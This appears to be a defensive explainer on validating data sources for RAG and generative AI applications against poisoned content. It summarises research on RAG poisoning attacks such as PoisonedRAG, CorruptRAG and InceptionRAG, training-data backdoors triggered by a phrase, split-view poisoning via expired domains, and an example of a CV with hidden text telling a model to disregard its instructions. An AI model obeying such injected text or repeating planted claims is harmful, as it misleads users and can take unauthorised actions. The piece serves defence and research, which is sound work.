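# Validating data sources for generative AI applications against poisoned content

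## What is poisoned content, and how does it enter an application?

Poisoned content is text, images or records that someone has placed in a system's data so that the system gives wrong answers or takes unwanted actions. In earlier machine learning, an attacker might add mislabelled examples to a classifier's training data. Generative AI applications give attackers more places to insert such content. These applications are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Ordinary software supplies the model with company documents, web pages, emails and users' files, most of which were written by people other than the developer. Anyone who can add to or change this material can influence an answer without touching the model or the user's question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues,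 2026) treats this as the central problem of the field.

Developers defend against poisoned content in two broad ways. Source validation means checking who produced a piece of content, whether anyone has altered it, and whether the application is allowed to use it for the intended purpose. Content screening means examining the content itself for signs of poisoning, whatever its source. How much either method can achieve depends on the route the text takes from its author to the model.

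### From a document to an answer

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a store of documents, called its knowledge base, and gives the model the best matches along with the question. For example, when an employee asks her company's assistant how much she may spend on a hotel in Leeds, much of the work behind the answer has already been done. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work*, which documents a RAG service from Amazon's cloud business, separates this preparation from the steps that follow a question, and OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes much the same sequence.

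The first step is collection, when the operator connects the assistant to a shared drive, an internal wiki and perhaps a travel agency's website. Everyone who can save a file to the drive, edit the wiki or publish on the agency's site can then write to the assistant's data, whether or not the operator realises it. The connection also stays open after the first import. In Amazon's service, changes to a source reach the knowledge base at the next synchronisation, according to AWS, so a check at the first import does not cover later edits.

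Software then converts each file to plain text. The file's author controls what text the converter finds, which can differ from what a reader sees. For example, a text extractor will pick up white letters on a white page that a person can't see. A reviewer who approves a document on screen may therefore not have seen everything the model will read. Xu and colleagues list a toolkit, PhantomText, that hides material for this loading step.

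Next the software cuts the text into passages. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens per passage (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. Outsiders don't control this step, but it affects the text they wrote. Because of the overlap, a planted sentence will usually appear in two passages. Cutting also separates text from its context, so a note on page one that the document is an old draft may end up in a different passage from the hotel limit on page three.

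A second program, the embedding model, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. One of OpenAI's older tools used 256 numbers per passage. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats two lists as arrows and scores how closely their directions match. The operator normally controls this step, unless someone has tampered with the embedding model, which Xu and colleagues record as a separate kind of attack. The lists go into an index, each with a pointer to the original document. Engineers call everything up to this point ingestion.

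When the employee types her question, the embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too, and the application looks for the passages whose lists are closest. OpenAI illustrates the search with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no keywords with the question but scores 65%. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a delicious moon cake scores 28%, although it shares the most keywords with the question. The scores measure relatedness, so changing 1969 to 1971 should hardly affect the first sentence's score, because the sentence would still be about the lunar landing. Attackers influence this step indirectly, by writing passages that will rank well for the questions they care about. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results by default, and a poisoned passage has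 to be among them.

The application then combines the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the passages that the search returned into a prompt, the complete text that the model receives. At least three parties have written parts of this prompt, and the company may never have heard of the people who wrote the passages. The model generates its answer from the whole prompt.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, put the process in two lines:

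R(q, D) = the k documents in D whose embeddings score closest to that of q

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the collection of documents, R the search, P the developer's instructions, F the model and y the answer. An attacker who can add a document to D can change y without changing q, P or F, so inspecting the model or the employee's question would reveal nothing wrong.

### The other entry points

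Poison can enter an application in several places besides the knowledge base, and the earliest is training. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of a widely used list of security risks from a non-profit software security project, identifies two training stages that can be poisoned: pre-training, in which a model learns from general data, and fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts it to a task. Developers typically scrape pre-training data from the open internet, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out in an early blog post, so a great many strangers can add to it. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and fewer people can reach them. In both cases the poison ends up in the model's parameters, where later checks on documents won't find it. It may also create a backdoor, which OWASP describes as leaving the model's behaviour unchanged until a particular trigger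 appears, making it hard to find by testing.

Insiders as well as outsiders can poison a company's data. AWS's *Security considerations for data in generative AI* warns that an insider could alter an internal dataset or knowledge base, hoping the AI will spread the false information. It also describes a chatbot that learns from its conversations, which a single user could flood with falsehoods.

Live web search skips ingestion. The application sends a query to a search engine and puts the resulting pages straight into the prompt, so the operator has no stored documents to inspect beforehand, and anyone with a website could write text that ends up in the prompt.

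Content enters the application directly through users' prompts and the files they upload. The user may be the attacker, or may be the victim, for example when asking for a summary of a document that someone else prepared. If an assistant has access to email and shared documents, a stranger needs only the user's email address to put text in front of the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre singles out assistants that can access email, files and calendars, because an injected instruction can make them expose data or take unauthorised actions.

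The last entry point is memory, the notes that some applications save from one session for use in another. AWS lists poisoning these notes as a threat to AI agents, which are applications that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If the application doesn't store where a note came from, a claim from a stranger's email may reappear weeks later as the application's own note.

How long poison lasts depends on where it enters. A poisoned web page affects the answers that the application fetches it for. In a knowledge base or a memory, poison persists until someone finds and removes it. OpenAI cautions that search results may still include a file for a short time after it is deleted. Poison in a model's parameters stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

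Researchers have studied how attackers plant content far more than how to block it at the point of entry. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin by planting content before the search. Of 56 defence papers, four focus mainly on the integrity of the knowledge base, and two of those four trace a bad answer back to its source passage afterwards. Most published defences therefore try to cope with poisoned content after it has entered. These counts measure researchers' attention, not how often attacks succeed.

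### False statements and hidden instructions

Poisoned content can be a false statement, which the model repeats because it treats the passage as evidence, or an instruction, which the model follows as if its user had given it. Security specialists call the second kind indirect prompt injection.

In the Leeds hotel example, the first would be an edit to the wiki page that gives the limit as £400 a night when the policy allows £150. The assistant then reports £400. The edited sentence is grammatical, on topic and free of commands, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. To catch the error, the application would have to compare the page with another source, such as the finance department's signed policy, or check whether the last editor was authorised to change the figure.

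*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the NCSC published in December 2025, gives an example of the second. A recruiter's system asks a model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate has added hidden text that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview. Fact-checking would not catch this text, because it makes no factual claim and everything else in the CV may be true. The risk depends on whether the document contains text addressed to the model, and whether the application would let that text determine any outcome.

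An operator can partly contain the damage from a hidden instruction by restricting what the model can do. For example, a model with no access to email cannot forward anyone's messages. But the false hotel limit does harm even without such access, because all it takes is for the employee to believe it.

Tran and colleagues describe attacks in which a passage has two segments, one to make it rank well in the search and one to steer the answer. They also describe poison that comes up only when a question contains a certain trigger, so an operator who tests a few ordinary questions sees nothing wrong.

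### Why the cure for database attacks does not carry over

Hidden instructions resemble SQL injection, a problem web developers already know. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a form field, such as the one for a surname. If the application pastes that text into a command written in SQL, the language of most databases, the database runs the attacker's fragment along with the rest. The standard defence is the parameterised query. The developer fixes the command in advance with a gap for the surname and sends the surname separately, so the database treats whatever the attacker types as a surname.

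AWS compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison David C considers dangerous. A database distinguishes between the commands it carries out and the data it stores, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's web page as one stream of tokens, and predicts what comes next. An application has no separate place to put the web page that would prevent the model from treating it as an instruction. David C recommends marking the boundaries with tags or warnings because this makes attacks harder, but these markers are also text in the same stream. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice, but not a hard security boundary.

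Blocking known bad phrases works less well against prompt injection than against SQL injection. SQL has a fixed grammar, but there are, in David C's words, "infinite ways to rephrase" an instruction in English. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed the way SQL injection can be, and that designers should plan for the attacks that get through.

A later paper turns this argument into mathematics. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts every token to numbers by the same table. The word "write" becomes the same list of numbers whether the developer or an attacker typed it, and no tag of origin travels with it. Suppose someone tried to tell from the model's internal numbers alone whether a piece of text came from a trusted party. With both origins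 equally likely, the lowest error rate that any method could reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie: 0 if their numbers follow the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero, and trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. The proof then adds that untrusted tokens feed into the same internal sums from which the model derives its decisions, and that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding one message. From this Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

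The result rules out a guarantee but leaves open how low the rate of successful attacks can go. For the model's deeper layers, the proof assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap, which is plausible. The theorem's security property requires only that a model's decisions stay the same when nothing but the encoding of a text changes, so a model could meet it and still obey a plainly worded order in a document. Pant and colleagues consider this property the minimum for an application that uses tools, so a failure to meet it is enough for their conclusion.

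They also name designs that the theorem does not cover. A developer can process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, prevent untrusted text from influencing decisions, or leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model. None of these designs would correct the hotel limit, because they guard against instructions in a document, and the wiki page contained no instructions.

### Origin, integrity and truth

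A check on content can establish three separate things: its origin (who produced it), its integrity (whether it has changed since then, or since some recorded moment), and its truth (whether its claims are correct). Most source checks establish at most the first two.

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's history, in a format developed by the standards body C2PA. C2PA (2025) states that a credential carries no judgement on whether the recorded history is "true". A valid credential shows that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a trusted list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, written jointly with the NCSC, defines content provenance (the record of where content came from and what has happened to it since) as factual information about history, "without making assertions about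 the value or truth of the content itself". It compares the service to that of a notary, who confirms a signer's identity and records the date, neither of which shows that the signed statement is true.

Both of the earlier examples would pass. The wiki page comes from the company's wiki, and an employee with permission to edit it changed the figure. If the operator recorded the page's fingerprint after the edit, the page will keep passing integrity checks with the wrong number in it. The CV comes from the candidate named on it and reached the recruiter exactly as he sent it, including the hidden line.

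It is still worth checking a document's origin and integrity. These checks prevent a stranger from passing off a page as the finance department's, detect changes made in transit, and help the operator find whom to ask when an answer turns out wrong. Their value as evidence that the content is true depends on the source. A signature from the finance department is good evidence for a hotel limit because that department sets the limit, but a verified account on a public forum shows only that the same person is posting again.

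## How much poisoned content does it take?

In laboratory tests, very little poisoned content is enough. A single planted passage can change a RAG application's answer to a chosen question more than 90% of the time, and 250 documents can put a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Both figures depend on what the researchers assumed an attacker could do, most importantly that the attacker could add text to the data.

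### Being found and being believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that text planted in the store must meet to change an answer. The search must return the text for the question the attacker is targeting (the retrieval condition), and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

A poisoned passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to give the attacker's answer, and text written for one condition may fail the other. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a public set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. They planted five passages per question in an application that retrieves five passages for each answer. Passages that only repeated the question filled all five places, but the model gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Passages that argued for the false answer, with no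 effort to rank well, filled about half the places and produced the attacker's answer on 69% of questions. Passages that did both filled 96% of the places and produced it on 97% of questions.

On another test set, HotpotQA, the false claims took 99% of the places without any help. Being on the right subject is often enough for a passage to be retrieved. Someone who edits the hotel limit on a company's wiki page has the same advantage, since the page was probably already the best match for the employee's question and will still be after the edit.

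In the main experiment by Zou and colleagues, the attacker knew the exact wording of each question and could add five passages per question to the knowledge base. He could not read the knowledge base, send questions to the model or inspect the search program. The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three test sets and used each set's own knowledge base: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million, from the web). With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack success rate, meaning the share of questions on which the attacker got the answer he wanted, was 97%, 99% and 91%, respectively. Without the poisoned passages, the application answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. For the seven other models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, the attack success rate was between 88% and 98%.

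### Why a large knowledge base gives little protection

Five passages among 2.7 million is about one in 536,000. Even so small a share can matter because the search discards almost everything before the model reads any of it. A planted passage about hotels has to outrank only the few genuine passages that answer the same question, not pages about pensions or parking.

An application usually retrieves only a few passages that support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in an application with no poisoned content. For most questions, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, and only a few questions had four. An attacker with five well-ranked passages therefore outnumbers them, however many documents the store holds.

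Zou and colleagues checked this with a larger store, a copy of English Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 95%, almost the same as before. It fell when they gave the model more than five passages per question, because only five were planted and the rest had to be clean. Adding documents to the store therefore helps an operator only if they bear on the same question and the search returns them.

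### From five passages to one

When the attacker planted five passages per question and the system retrieved five, the model often received only poisoned passages. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test doesn't show whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence, because the passages hardly conflict. The objection has some force. When Zhang and colleagues limited the PoisonedRAG attacker to one passage per question, the attack succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and 52% with GPT-4o.

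The CorruptRAG attack recovers most of the loss. Unlike an ordinary false statement, its single passage mentions the correct answer and presents it as out of date, which gives the model a reason to discount the other passages. On Natural Questions, the two versions of the attack succeeded 95% and 97% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, and 85% and 89% with GPT-4o. Letting the model read 30 passages instead of five made little difference. The attacker needs to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the application beforehand.

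*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues) describes another single-document attack, AuthChain, designed to work on more complicated questions as well. It supports the false answer with a chain of evidence and an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compares AuthChain with its own attack, also called ToxicRAG, which presents the false answer as a recent correction to established knowledge. The comparison used four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On the Natural Questions dataset, AuthChain succeeded 80–83% of the time and ToxicRAG 86–91%. On MS-MARCO, the figures were 53–61% and 61–63%.

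These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Lu and colleagues indexed only the clean passages that belonged to their 100 test questions, between 115 and 127 passages for Natural Questions. They then added one planted document per question, so nearly half of the index was poison. On MS-MARCO, where the index held 9,139 clean passages, the search returned a planted document for only 66% of questions. When Lu and colleagues reran the attack to compare search programs, one run with the same stated settings as the main experiment had a success rate of 71% instead of 88%. That difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of five to nine points over AuthChain on Natural Questions, so it is unclear which attack works better. CorruptRAG, which Korn has since tested in a store of 2.7 million passages, is stronger evidence that a single document can often be enough.

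### The same poison in different applications

Korn kept the model and the poison the same and changed the application around them. He used GPT-5-mini and 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, all questions for which the ordinary search already returned a passage with the correct answer. The attacker could add one document per question, either a CorruptRAG passage or a plain false passage written in an encyclopedic style with no attempt to rank well or discredit other sources.

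He compared four designs:

- Plain RAG searches once, and the model answers from the ten best passages.
- In the agent design, the model can search again, reword its query and open single documents before it answers.
- In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and discuss their answers, and another copy combines the results.
- In the recursive design, the model writes small programs to sort and compare all the passages from every article on the topic, typically about 2,600 of them.

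| Design | Correct answers without poison | Success of CorruptRAG passage | Success of plain false passage, when the search returned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Each success rate covers only the questions that the design answered correctly without poison. The debate design failed to give a definite answer to 41% of questions even on clean data, and Korn warns that his version differs from the original, so its row is weak evidence about debate in general.

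The plain false passage is the closest of these to the altered hotel limit, and it also resembles an honest mistake or an old policy that nobody deleted. In plain RAG, it misled the model about half the time when the search returned it, even though a passage with the right answer was available. An agent that could look for confirmation was much harder to mislead this way, though a typical answer took 11 seconds instead of 6.4.

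The agent failed far more often against the CorruptRAG passage. Korn measured how much of that passage's advantage over the plain passage came from retrieval and how much from persuasion. In plain RAG the gap was 50 percentage points. About 18 points came from better retrieval, since the search returned the CorruptRAG passage for practically every question and the plain passage for about 62%. The other 32 remained when he compared only questions for which the search had returned both, so they reflect how persuasive the text was. For the agent, persuasion accounted for 30 of the 35 points, and better filtering of search results would not remove most of that effect. The agent repeated the attack's language about outdated sources in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for plain RAG.

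The recursive design resisted poisoning best, but the experiment can't show why. Its model may have reasoned better about the conflict, or the one planted document may have had less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. The design was also slow, taking about 80 seconds per answer.

Adding a reranker takes fewer resources. A reranker is a second program that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates before they reach the model. It estimates relevance more accurately than a comparison of embeddings can. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers on ordinary data with no poisoned examples. Their application fetched 100 candidates and kept the top five. They also added the user's question to every candidate before scoring, so a planted passage that already contained the question gained no advantage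 from it.

Attacks designed for applications without a reranker succeeded less often when the application had one. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, with five planted documents per question and Llama 3 8B as the model, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 73% to 35%. The rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell from 86% to 3% and from 85% to 27%. The reranker also slightly raised the application's accuracy on clean data, so many operators would want one anyway.

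Yang and colleagues then wrote new poison designed to get past the reranker. An attacker who knew nothing about the reranker succeeded on 63% of questions. An attacker who could study it, and who changed about 1% of the characters in the poisoned text to raise the score the reranker gave it, succeeded on 72%, or 59% with a single document. On MS-MARCO, the second attacker succeeded on 53% of questions with five documents and 32% with one. A reranker therefore makes careless attacks much less effective, but an adaptive attacker, who designs poison to pass the defence, recovers much of the loss. The exact percentages may not carry over to stronger systems, because the models in this study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and the application answered only about a third of the Natural Questions correctly without any poison.

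### Do the results hold for newer models?

Zou first posted *PoisonedRAG* in February 2024 and presented it with colleagues at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It tested models from 2023 or earlier, so its 97% figure does not measure how products on sale in late 2026 perform. *CorruptRAG* tested models up to GPT-4o, and the studies of ToxicRAG and of rerankers used small open models, so Korn's test of GPT-5-mini is the better guide to newer systems.

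In that test, one CorruptRAG passage among ten still misled plain RAG on 82% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The comparable figure for GPT-4o-mini was 95%, but Korn chose his questions differently and gave the model twice as many passages, so the difference doesn't measure progress between the two models. The basic finding that one well-written poisoned passage can outweigh several unpoisoned ones has held up.

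Greater model capability may not fix this by itself. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false claim across two passages, neither of which states it, so that the model infers it by combining them. With two planted passages among ten, the attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models, which usually reason better, were more vulnerable. The attacker could test variations on the application itself up to 25 times per question, which is more access than in the other studies. However, Korn cites an earlier benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than others. Vulnerability evidently differs between model families, and none of these experiments covers the largest models of late 2026.

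### Poison in training data

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be fairly safe, because they learn from so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption directly. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

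The researchers wanted a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, a score of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, yet the effect was about the same.

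The share of poisoned content is a poor measure of risk in both retrieval and training, but for different reasons. In retrieval, most of the document store never reaches the model. In training, the model processes all the clean text, which dilutes the poison, but larger models also need fewer examples to learn, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution.

Producing gibberish is a narrow goal and a nuisance, and the team chose it largely because they could measure it during training without further steps. They also tested two other goals. In one experiment, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In both, success again depended mainly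 on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

The figure of 250 documents may not hold for every model or purpose. The largest models in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and some current models are far larger. The main experiments also tested models straight after pre-training, before any fine-tuning. A subtler attack, such as planting a false belief about one company, might need more documents or fewer. For source validation, the important finding is that a developer can't rely on the size of a training set to make a few hundred bad pages harmless.

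### What the experiments take for granted

For a RAG application, the chance that an attack succeeds is a product of three others:

P(attacker's answer) = P(text enters the store) × P(search returns it) × P(model follows it)

Each factor is conditional on the success of the step before it. The experiments put the poison into the store directly, which sets the first factor to 1, and their success rates measure the other two. Lu and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether any real deployment would give an attacker this kind of write access. Other authors point to public sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, where anyone can post but moderators may remove the content.

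Suppose that checks at the point of entry stop nine out of ten planted passages. A 97% success rate then falls to about 10% per attempt. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep posting would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. How much the checks protect an application therefore depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. A stranger with throwaway accounts loses almost nothing, but an employee who edits the company wiki under her own name may lose her job.

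Most of these studies also assume that the attacker knows the question. Xu and colleagues found that 33 of 64 attack papers fix the target in advance and let the attacker know it, although their count includes attacks that steal data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues object that attackers have to plant their text before anyone asks the question, so they can rarely know its exact wording.

In practice, an attacker may not need to know the exact wording of a user's question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 87% of them, down from 97%. The subject is often easy to guess, since employees of any company with a travel policy will ask about hotel limits. Xu and colleagues also list attacks that target a whole topic. GASLITE writes text designed to rank well for questions about a concept, without the attacker having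 seen those questions, and MIRAGE invents typical users and generates questions they would likely ask.

Benchmark success rates may also overstate the danger for questions that call for an explanation. Benchmarks favour questions with one short answer because a program can mark them, and Korn found that these were also the easiest to attack. The questions on which all four of his designs tended to fail had a median answer length of 15 characters, while those that tended to resist attack had longer answers in several parts, with a median of 56 characters.

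In other respects, the benchmarks are easier to defend than a real application might be. Korn made sure that a correct passage was available for every question, but a company's store may hold only one page on a subject, and if that page is poisoned, nothing contradicts it. Answers to the Natural Questions also come from Wikipedia, so a model may have learned some of them in training and be less affected by a false passage, but it is unlikely to have learned a company's hotel limit.

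## Can an application verify a document's origin and integrity?

In most of the RAG experiments above, researchers put the poison into the store themselves. An operator can try to keep poison out by checking where each document came from and whether anyone has changed it. Most of these checks are older than generative AI. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends some form of every check described below.

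### Approved sources and write access

An application can check each document's address against a list of approved sources and discard the document if there is no match. Dokis, a small Python package for RAG applications, removes passages that came from unlisted web addresses before they reach the prompt. A match shows where the text came from, but not who wrote it or whether the page has changed since the operator approved the site.

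Checking a document's address against a list of approved sources takes almost no computation, but people have to choose the sources and review the choice from time to time. Choosing is easy for a question about a hotel limit and harder for general questions. A strict list excludes correct information from sources that nobody has reviewed. It also fails when an approved address changes hands, or when an approved site publishes text from people its owner doesn't control, such as readers' comments.

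A company that owns the repository can also control who may write to it. It could let all staff read the travel policy but allow only three people in finance to edit it, with a second person approving each edit. Every change then comes from an account with permission. However, updates take longer, and some mistakes go uncorrected because most employees can no longer fix the ones they spot.

Write control protects only the documents it covers. If the assistant also searches a wiki that anyone in the company can edit, a wiki page about hotel limits may outrank the protected policy in the search results. Someone with direct access to the index could add passages without touching any document. Permission is also tied to an account, so a dishonest employee with access can pass the check, as can someone who steals an authorized employee's password.

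### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, changing one digit gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. The operator computes h = H(x) when approving the file x. Later, the application computes H(x′) for the file it finds in the same place. If the result matches h, the file is unchanged.

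Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second for an ordinary document. Storing the hash safely is harder, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash can make the altered file pass the check. The operator also has to decide what to hash. A hash of the original file does not cover the passages that ingestion makes from it, so someone could alter a passage in the index without changing the file's hash.

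An operator can verify passages with a Merkle tree. Software hashes every passage, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which represents the whole collection. To check one passage among 2.7 million, the application needs about 22 hashes from the tree, because each level has half as many hashes as the level below. *TrustRAG* (2026), which proposes a committee to score the credibility of sources, describes such a protocol, in which one signer commits to a snapshot of the documents. The paper points out that trustworthiness in this protocol is a matter of provenance, meaning that the passage is unmodified. A false passage that was already in the snapshot would therefore pass.

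*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different risk to integrity, that a dishonest provider skips the search or overstates the quality of its data. Its zero-knowledge proofs let the provider show that it followed the procedure without revealing its documents. This helps a customer who distrusts the provider, but an honest provider with a poisoned document could produce the same proof.

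### Signatures and logs

A hash identifies a file, and a digital signature also identifies its author. The author holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to make the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. An attacker who replaces the file and its hash still can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key.

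The NSA recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. It also advises using signature methods that would withstand attacks by quantum computers, and trusted certificate authorities, which vouch for the link between a public key and a named person. Managing the keys takes more effort than computing the signatures, because somebody has to issue keys to every author, protect them, and cancel them when people leave.

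A valid signature shows that someone used the signer's key to approve exactly this text, though that person may not have been the signer. It also doesn't show that the text is current. For example, an attacker could replace the current travel policy with last year's version, which would pass the check because its signature is still valid.

In an append-only log, an editor updates a document by adding a new entry and leaving the earlier ones in place. Each entry records a change and contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry breaks every link that follows. The NSA also advises signing the log, so that no single party can change data without leaving a trace. It advises developers to verify the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

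The NSA acknowledges that logs take up storage and can conflict with the need to delete data. Logs also record an authorised person's mistaken or dishonest edit in the same way as a correct one. In that case, they are mainly useful later, when someone wants to trace a wrong answer to its source.

### Content credentials

Hashes and logs work best when one organisation controls the repository. Content Credentials, the C2PA records, suit files that arrive from outside because the signed history travels with the file. For example, a news photograph can carry a record of who took it and how it was later edited. The NSA recommends Content Credentials for tracking media, but they don't show whether the content is true.

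A file has credentials only if the people who create and edit it use them. An operator who accepts only files with credentials would lose everything from authors who don't use them. If the operator also accepts files without credentials, an attacker can easily evade the check by removing the credential, because the file will then look like one that never had any.

RAG makes verification harder because the credential is attached to the file, while the model receives passages of plain text. Unless the application checks the credential during ingestion and stores the result with every passage, that information is lost by the time someone asks a question.

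### One policy document, from approval to answer

Suppose the finance department writes a travel policy with a hotel limit of £150. The finance director approves and signs it. Software hashes the file, adds an entry to the log, converts the file to text, and hashes each passage before storing it. The application verifies the file at every synchronisation and verifies each passage before giving it to the model.

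| What happens next | Result of the checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes £150 to £400 in the file | The hash differs and the signature fails | Caught |
| Someone changes the stored passage and leaves the file alone | The file passes, but the passage's hash differs | Caught only if the application also hashes passages |
| Someone puts back last year's policy | The old signature is valid, but the log lists a newer version | Caught only if the application consults the log |
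| A thief signs a £400 version from the finance director's account | Everything passes | Missed |
| The director approves a draft with the wrong limit | Everything passes | Missed |
| The approved file contains hidden text that nobody saw on screen | Everything passes, because the hash covers the hidden text too | Missed |

The first three cases involve people who lack authority to change the policy, but in the last three the change has the company's own approval, so stronger cryptography wouldn't help. A second approver would make the thief's task harder, because he would need two accounts. Once the company discovers the theft, it can use the log to find which documents the stolen account signed and when, and withdraw them together. To catch the wrong limit in the draft, somebody has to know the right one or compare the draft with another source.

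The company also has to decide what the assistant should do when a check fails. If the assistant drops the document, an attacker who can alter the file but can't forge a signature can still leave employees without a travel policy or make the assistant answer from the unprotected wiki. The company can avoid this by keeping the last approved copy and having the assistant use it until someone investigates.

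### Expired domains and split-view poisoning

When nobody makes these checks, an outsider can get content into a web-scale training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how, whereas earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker could do so and studied the effects.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would raise privacy and copyright problems, so the publisher releases only the list. Developers download the images themselves, perhaps years later, from whoever then controls each address. The publisher and the developer may therefore see different images at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits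 this difference "split-view poisoning".

Expired domain names make the attack cheap. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain, anyone can eventually register it and put new images at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, because those are in the publisher's list, and the attack affects only developers who download the images after the purchase.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets. In seven datasets of captioned images, expired domains had hosted 0.29% to 1.51% of the images. In three older datasets of faces, the share was 3.7% to 6.5%. Not all of these domains were for sale, so they calculated how much of each dataset an attacker with a given budget could control by first buying the domains with the most images per dollar.

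One person with modest savings could afford the attack. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. The paper gives inconsistent figures for $1,000. In the text, the minimum share it would buy ranges from 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets, but in the table it ranges from 0.01% to 0.61%.

New datasets are vulnerable too. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have taken control of 0.1% of its image addresses by buying expired domains for less than $1,000. Its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains collected first had expired by then.

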